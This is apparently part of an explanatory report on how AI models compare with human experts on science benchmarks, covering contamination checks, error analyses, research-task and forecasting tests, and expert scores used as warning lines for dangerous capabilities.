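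The researchers compared 16 models' average scores on original and rewritten questions. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, and Beyond-AIME is a harder, less widely used set of similar problems.

| Benchmark | Original questions | Rewritten questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 points |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 points |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 point |
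| GPQA Diamond | 79.3% | 79.4% | +0.2 points |

The 2024 competition had been in circulation longer than the 2025 one, and scores on it fell twice as far, which fits memorisation well. GPQA Diamond is also hard and widely circulated, yet the average score on it barely changed. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest scores on the original questions, dropped by 1.9 and 1.0 points. They still scored about 15 points above the experts' 69.7%, although no experts answered the rewritten questions.

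Cheng and colleagues do not treat the GPQA result as a test for memorisation, because the new answers were validated by language models rather than calculated by a program. This process may have favoured variants that are easy for models, which could cancel out a drop in scores from unfamiliar wording. The variants also kept the multiple-choice format.

Rewriting the questions is also a less sensitive test for memorisation when models are already good. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 10% of the questions but could have solved 80% of those anyway. Memorisation then adds only two points to its score, which would be hard to detect. For the same reason, it would take a lot of memorisation to produce a 26-point lead over the experts.

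Other checks have different limitations. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for copies of 513 MMLU questions together with their correct answers. This search can show that a model might have seen a question, but not that the question was in its training data.

Statistical detectors look for signs of memorisation in a model's behaviour, such as unusually uniform answers. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested several detectors on a model that researchers had deliberately contaminated and then trained further with reinforcement learning. On GPQA, two detectors that use only the model's output scored 51% to 54%, where 50% is chance. A method that uses a second model for reference scored about 86%. Developers use this kind of training to build reasoning models, and more of it made the evidence of contamination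 harder to find.

A private test set avoids some of these problems. HLE's organisers use theirs periodically, according to Scale Labs. If the private and public questions are equally difficult, a lower score on the private ones would suggest memorisation. But a private set can't be used to tell whether a model was trained on the textbook or paper behind a question, and testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

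None of these methods counts memorised laws, reactions or standard techniques as contamination, nor should they, since experts rely on such knowledge too.

### The questions GPT-5.6-Sol still missed

The clearest evidence of a current weakness comes from the Yale-led physics audit. After reviewers corrected or removed faulty questions, Ansari and colleagues examined the 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol answered correctly at most once in four attempts. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their published scores.

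| Benchmark | Questions | Never solved | Solved once |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 116 | 10 | 9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 49 | 1 | 4 |
| CritPt | 54 | 3 | 3 |
| PHYBench | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 3 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 82 | 5 | 1 |
| All six | 462 | 26 | 19 |

A few of these questions could still be faulty. Reviewers checked 98 HLE-Physics questions, but only 12 of those remain in the corrected set, so at least seven of the 19 questions missed in that set were never audited. Their answer keys are probably right, because the model's answers matched them in the audit run, but nobody has confirmed this.

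Ansari and colleagues describe three common kinds of mistake:

On one HLE question, the model seems to have answered a related question instead of the one asked. The question asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams used to organise calculations in quantum field theory. A symmetry factor counts the ways to rearrange a diagram's parts without changing it. All four attempts correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192. But the model then added their reciprocals, 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128, and answered 35/384, or about 0.09. Physicists normally divide by symmetry factors, so the model may have done the more familiar calculation.

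**Overlooking allowed cases.** In all four attempts at a CMT-Benchmark question, a system of electrons was judged to be superconducting, meaning it can carry a current without resistance. A parameter called *t* controls how easily electrons hop from one site to the next, and the question explicitly allows *t* = 0. At that value, the electrons can still form pairs, as they do in a superconductor, but they can't move, so the system isn't superconducting.

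All four attempts at one HLE question used a result outside its scope. The question is about a projectile that explodes in flight. The centre of mass of the fragments continues along the original path as long as they are all in the air. The attempts applied this rule to the places where the fragments land, although the fragments can land at different times.

An example with invented numbers shows why that fails. A projectile is 80 metres up and moving horizontally at 25 metres per second. With gravity at 10 m/s² and no air resistance, it would land intact four seconds later, 100 metres further on. But it splits into equal halves, one moving down at 30 metres per second and the other up at the same speed, and both keep their forward speed. They land after two and eight seconds, at 50 and 200 metres. Their midpoint is 125 metres, not the 100 metres the rule gives.

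In each of these cases, the model had the relevant physics knowledge but strayed from the question or misjudged when a rule applies. These errors show a weakness in reasoning, but a limited one, since the model solved 417 of the 462 questions at least twice in four attempts.

### Would human experts make the same mistakes?

Ansari and colleagues did not give the 45 questions to physicists, so we don't know whether people would have done better. Some of the faulty answer keys in the audit show that question writers make very similar mistakes.

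One UGPhysics question asks whether a particle on a spring can ever return to its equilibrium position sooner with weak friction than with critical damping, the amount of friction usually described as giving the fastest return. The answer in the key is no. But critical damping is only the fastest way to settle without overshooting, and the question doesn't rule out overshooting. If released from rest, a weakly damped particle passes through the equilibrium position in a finite time, while a critically damped one approaches it but never reaches it. Whoever wrote the key applied a correct result where it doesn't hold, as GPT-5.6-Sol did with the exploding projectile.

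The original answer key to a CMT-Benchmark question about a magnet omitted a transition that occurs when one parameter is zero, much as the model missed the case *t* = 0. GPQA's expert validators also admitted to making a mistake in about 9% of their answers, although this figure includes mistakes of every kind.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and language models often fail on the same everyday problems, including some where changing a single word changes the result. In most of the categories it tested, one small model's answers were as similar to individual people's answers as those people's were to each other's. The paper did not test experts or graduate-level science.

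These examples show that people make the same kinds of mistake, but not how often. To find out, researchers would need to give physicists both questions the model solved and questions it missed. If the physicists saw only the 45 missed questions, the comparison would favour them for the same reason that adversarial filtering does.

### Inability and unreliability

Solving a problem on only some attempts is a different weakness from never solving it. On the corrected HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's pass@4 was about 13 points above its mean@4, so it could solve many more questions than it solved on a typical attempt.

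The model got 227 of its 1,848 attempts wrong across all six corrected benchmarks. It made 104 of these errors on the 26 questions it never solved, and the other 123 (54%) on questions it answered correctly at least once. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, but unreliability seems to cause at least as many errors as inability. Voting over 64 attempts recovered few of GPT-4o's errors in 2024, so its errors were more consistent.

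*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) studied unreliability on much easier questions. The test, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, has 544 elementary prompts in groups of four similar ones. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

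The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. They scored 100% when one success was enough, but averaged 85.8% when every answer in a group had to be right. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% on this stricter measure (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A drop of this size is not surprising, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent questions all right 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

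The test probably exaggerates how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because each group started from a prompt that at least one of five chosen models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra thinking helped much less there than it did on text. Visual errors such as miscounting mugs in a picture are weak evidence about whether a model can derive a result in quantum mechanics.

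Strong models can still fail on text questions. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* mentions a grade-school mathematics problem that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly gets wrong. But the problem is close to a trick question, and people get it wrong too.

Experts are also inconsistent, but their reliability is harder to measure because they would remember a repeated question. A model can attempt the same question four times with no memory of its earlier answers. Researchers could give each expert several variants of a problem, as Kelly and colleagues did with models. None of the expert baselines for GPQA include such a test, so we can't tell whether the best models are more or less reliable than the experts they outscore.

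## What follows when a model outscores the experts?

The best models answer about 96% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly, and the experts answered about 70%. People draw three different claims from results like this, and each needs its own evidence:

- The model answers these questions better than the people who took the test. A fair comparison on the same questions is enough to show this.
- The model knows the field better than specialists do. To show this, evaluators would have to give both sides new questions from across the whole field, including questions without answer options.
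- The model can do a scientist's work. This requires finished pieces of research, judged by the standards that apply to people's research.

Outscoring experts on GPQA shows only that a model is better at answering the test's questions. When o1 beat OpenAI's panel of PhDs in 2024, OpenAI cautioned that this did not make the model "more capable than a PhD in all respects".

A GPQA score is weak evidence of how well a model knows a whole field. Its Diamond subset has only 19 biology questions, and they were not selected to represent what a biologist knows. On a podcast by Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, argued that a model with a high GPQA score can be expected to solve other self-contained graduate-level problems. GPQA was not designed to measure how much that ability helps a working scientist.

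Results on newer questions support Burnham's expectation. *ScienceArena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 93% on four physics and chemistry olympiads from 2026, although the exam papers could have been in its training data. Olympiads are for school students, and scores are lower on specialised material. In *FrontierMat* (2026), a set of research problems about materials, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%. A much smaller open-weight model's score rose from 36.7% to 55.4% after extra training in the subject. So even a leading general model may lack some of a specialist's knowledge, though the extra training could have taught the small model the benchmark's style of question.

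Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski admitted he had expected more from GPQA. He said that someone who had heard in 2020 that AI would solve such questions would have predicted much larger economic effects than the world saw when models scored about 50%. Burnham replied that the enormous investment in AI since then suggests the scores were a sign of something important.

### Research problems with a marking scheme

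FrontierScience, by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, has two levels. For the Olympiad level, 42 former medallists and national coaches wrote new problems with short answers. For the Research level, 45 scientists wrote problems of the kind that come up in a research project and take at least three to five hours to solve. One of these problems is about how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-containing dye molecule affects its electronic structure and reactivity.

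Each Research problem is marked out of ten points, some of them for intermediate steps. A language model marks each answer, and an answer with at least seven points counts as solved. A model can therefore get a low score even if much of its work is partly correct. If it earned six points on every problem it would score 0%, and with one more point on each it would score 100%.

The first results came from OpenAI, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* lists them for several models. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own AI system, gives newer Research scores.

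| Model | Olympiad | Research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | | 55.0% |
| Apodex 1.1, as a team of agents | | 63.3% |

The rise from 25% to 63% is too large to be luck, even though the public Research set has only 60 problems and a standard error of about six points. But the test conditions also changed, since OpenAI tested its models without web browsing and Apodex's agents had tools. OpenAI had also removed or rewritten problems that its own models solved, so the set may be unusually hard for those models, which could explain part of DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.5.

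No scientists have taken FrontierScience under test conditions. Wang and colleagues left a human baseline to future work, noting that the problems are so specialised that a baseline might need experts in each exact specialty. As with HLE, the scores therefore can't show whether models do better or worse than scientists.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Scientists often have to guess how an experiment will turn out before deciding whether to run it. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in models and people. Specialists turned experiments from papers published after March 2025 into 405 questions. Each describes the set-up and the measurements, and the test-taker has to predict the result without searching the web.

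The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. The human baseline is fairly good, since three quarters of the experts had doctorates and each answered questions in their own subfield. The best model's six-point lead is only about twice its standard error by the simple formula, and that model was the highest scorer of 15, so part of its lead is probably luck.

The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Both rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% at every rating.

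Suppose a laboratory has 100 planned experiments and wants to skip the ten with the most predictable results. If an expert chooses the ten and predicts their results, about eight predictions will be right, compared with about two if a model does both. The two could still have the same overall accuracy of 20%, because the expert would do worse than the model on the other 90.

The experts can't have found many results highly predictable. If they got 80% right in the top group and at least 5% right in every other group, the top group can contain at most a fifth of the questions, because a larger share would put their overall score above 20%. Models were also more accurate on the questions that experts had rated as feasible, so a scientist could use such ratings to decide when to rely on a model's prediction.

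The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. Current models may predict better or judge their own predictions better.

### Forecasting scientific advances

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models forecast scientific advances. Their test, CUSP, uses 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Models had to predict whether an advance would happen by a given date, which technical approach would make it possible, and when it would appear. They also had to propose an approach of their own.

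GPT-5.4 was the best of the six models at picking the right approach. It chose correctly from a list 79% of the time, where chance is 25%. When it had to propose an approach without a list, its proposals earned 5.0 out of 10 overall and only 3.3 for how closely they matched the approach that worked. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen at all 49% of the time, no better than chance. The other models scored between 45% and 53%.

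One of the advances was a study of drugs that strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. The study appeared in December 2025. GPT-5.4 predicted that it would not appear by then and, when asked for a date, guessed November 2029.

The coin-toss result may reflect the questions as much as the models. GPT-5.4 answered no to the drug question partly on the sensible grounds that such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by any particular date. A cautious scientist might answer no to most claims this specific, including the true ones. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from before its training cutoff, which it could have read about. If a model does equally badly on past advances, its score is poor evidence of how well it predicts future ones. Wu and colleagues compare the models with chance rather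 than with scientists, so their results do not show that people forecast any better.

### Whole research projects

The most direct evidence on whether AI can do a scientist's work comes from giving agents an entire project. For *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks. The agent receives a short brief, like one a supervisor might give a new student, and must read the literature, choose a method, do the calculations and write a paper. The agent passes only if its numerical results match the reference values and its paper meets every essential requirement set by the physicist who did the original work.

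You et al. tested 22 models, some at more than one setting, with three attempts at each task. The best result was 46 passes in 168 attempts, or 27%. The original projects took about 270 days each on average, so the best agents can sometimes complete work that took a physicist months. But the physicists had already published the research behind 18 of the tasks, and a model may have known some of those results in advance.

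Physicists who reviewed GPT-6 Astra's attempts by hand found that its main weaknesses were a lack of rigor in its reasoning and a lack of expert intuition. Gaps in its knowledge of physics mattered less. A model can therefore know the physics a project needs and still fail to complete it, so a high score on a knowledge test is weak evidence that it can do research.

Summarising medical evidence is also still difficult for models. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares models' conclusions with those of 185 published reviews of health research. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the models tested in September, reproduced 45% of the reviews' factual content, and 44% of its own content was correct.

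Scores on practical research tasks can rise quickly, though. On Terminal-Bench Science, OpenAI reports 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.6% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

### Why has AI solved open problems in mathematics but few in physics?

In 2026, AI solved many open problems in mathematics. Ansari and colleagues cite results including OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The previous best bound was 240, according to OpenAI.

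The Yale-led team then tried similar GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents did not fully solve any of them and made considerably less progress than such agents have made in mathematics. A general weakness in physics is unlikely to explain this, because GPT-5.6-Sol scores close to 90% on most of the team's corrected physics benchmarks.

One likely reason is that mathematical answers are easier to check. A proof is either valid or not, and a computer can often verify it line by line. An agent that finds a correct solution on 1% of its attempts has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but it needs a reliable checker to tell which solution is correct.

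Part of solving a physics problem is deciding which effects to ignore and which approximation to use. No program can confirm that those choices were right, and sometimes only an experiment can. The Navier–Stokes result fits this explanation. The equations come from physics, but the question about them is stated exactly in mathematical terms, so a proof settles it.

The important difference is whether the agent can check its answer while it is still working. FrontierPhysics also has reference values, but only the graders see them. In software, an agent can often run its program and compare the output with what it should be. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski said that AI systems kept making progress on programming tasks that might take a person weeks, because the tasks were specified so precisely that the systems could tell how far they had got.

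Checking may not be the whole explanation. AI companies have put a lot of effort into mathematics, and Ansari and colleagues used a kind of agent that had already succeeded there. The physics trial was also small. Agents that could solve one open problem in ten would still fail on all five problems 59% of the time. The lack of progress on the physics problems is therefore better evidence of a difference between the two fields than the lack of complete solutions.

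AI models have also helped derive new results in physics. Ansari and colleagues cite several cases, including a solution to an open problem in theoretical physics. In these cases, the models had expert guidance or an outside way to verify the answer, which is further evidence that checking matters.

### Expert scores as warning lines for dangerous abilities

Expert baselines also inform safety decisions. A model that can replace a trained biologist's advice might help someone without that training make a biological weapon. Evaluators can't test this by having volunteers make a dangerous pathogen, so they use harmless substitutes, such as questions about why a laboratory experiment failed, and treat matching the experts' score as a warning sign. The UK's AI Security Institute compares models with PhD-level scientists on biology and chemistry questions of this kind. Developers run similar tests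 before releasing a model, including the Virology Capabilities Test and versions of ProtocolQA without answer options.

Cybersecurity evaluators depend less on such substitutes because they can safely let a model attack a test system. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its safety framework, partly because the model, without its usual safeguards, had used previously unknown flaws to break into well-protected web browsers. Evaluators can interpret that result without an expert's test score.

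In biology, the verdict can depend on how evaluators measured the experts. Take an invented model that scores 50% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting:

| Who set the baseline | Baseline | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists outside their specialty, in a hurry | 35% | Above expert level |
| Specialists with enough time and their usual tools | 55% | Slightly below expert level |
| A committee of specialists | 75% | Far below expert level |

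If the expert baseline is too low, a model looks more capable relative to experts than it is. This makes the model more impressive in an advertisement, but in a safety test it errs on the side of caution. The developer may add safeguards that the model doesn't need, and these can get in the way of legitimate researchers. If the baseline is too high, the developer may release a dangerous model without enough protection.

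Some comparisons between models and experts could be reversed more easily than others. On the Virology Capabilities Test, virologists would have matched OpenAI's o3 only if better conditions had almost doubled their score. The best models' lead over experts on WMDP's chemistry questions is similarly large. But o1-preview was slightly ahead of the experts on ProtocolQA and slightly behind them on BioLP-bench, so an evaluator could have reached either conclusion depending on which test they chose.

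A baseline error matters less when models are improving quickly. If regulators had set a warning line on GPQA Diamond in 2024, putting it at 81.2% instead of 69.7% would have delayed the warning by only three months, from o1 to o3. If progress were slower, the same difference could delay the warning by years.

Developers defend these thresholds mainly as a precaution. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but could no longer rule it out. On this view, passing an expert's score is a reason for more safeguards and testing, even without proof that the model could help anyone build a weapon.

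This is a good defence of a low baseline, but it doesn't show that a model scoring below the experts is safe, because the person it might help is not an expert. Suppose a beginner would score 5% on a troubleshooting test, an expert 22% and a model 20%. The model could quadruple the beginner's score despite scoring below the expert. The expert's score can therefore be the wrong threshold even if evaluators have measured it perfectly.

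A high score can also overstate how much a model would help a beginner in the laboratory. A model may far outscore virologists on written questions, while a beginner who follows its advice still contaminates every sample. Even with perfect advice, someone could fail because they lack skill with laboratory equipment or access to materials.

Many of these tests are also becoming less useful for warning that a model is dangerous. Once every new model scores well above the experts, comparing it with them can't show whether it is more dangerous than the last one. Evaluators could learn more from a trial in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory work, some with a model's help and some without. Such a trial costs far more than a question set and takes much longer, but it measures how much the model helps, which evaluators would otherwise have to infer by comparing its score with an expert's.
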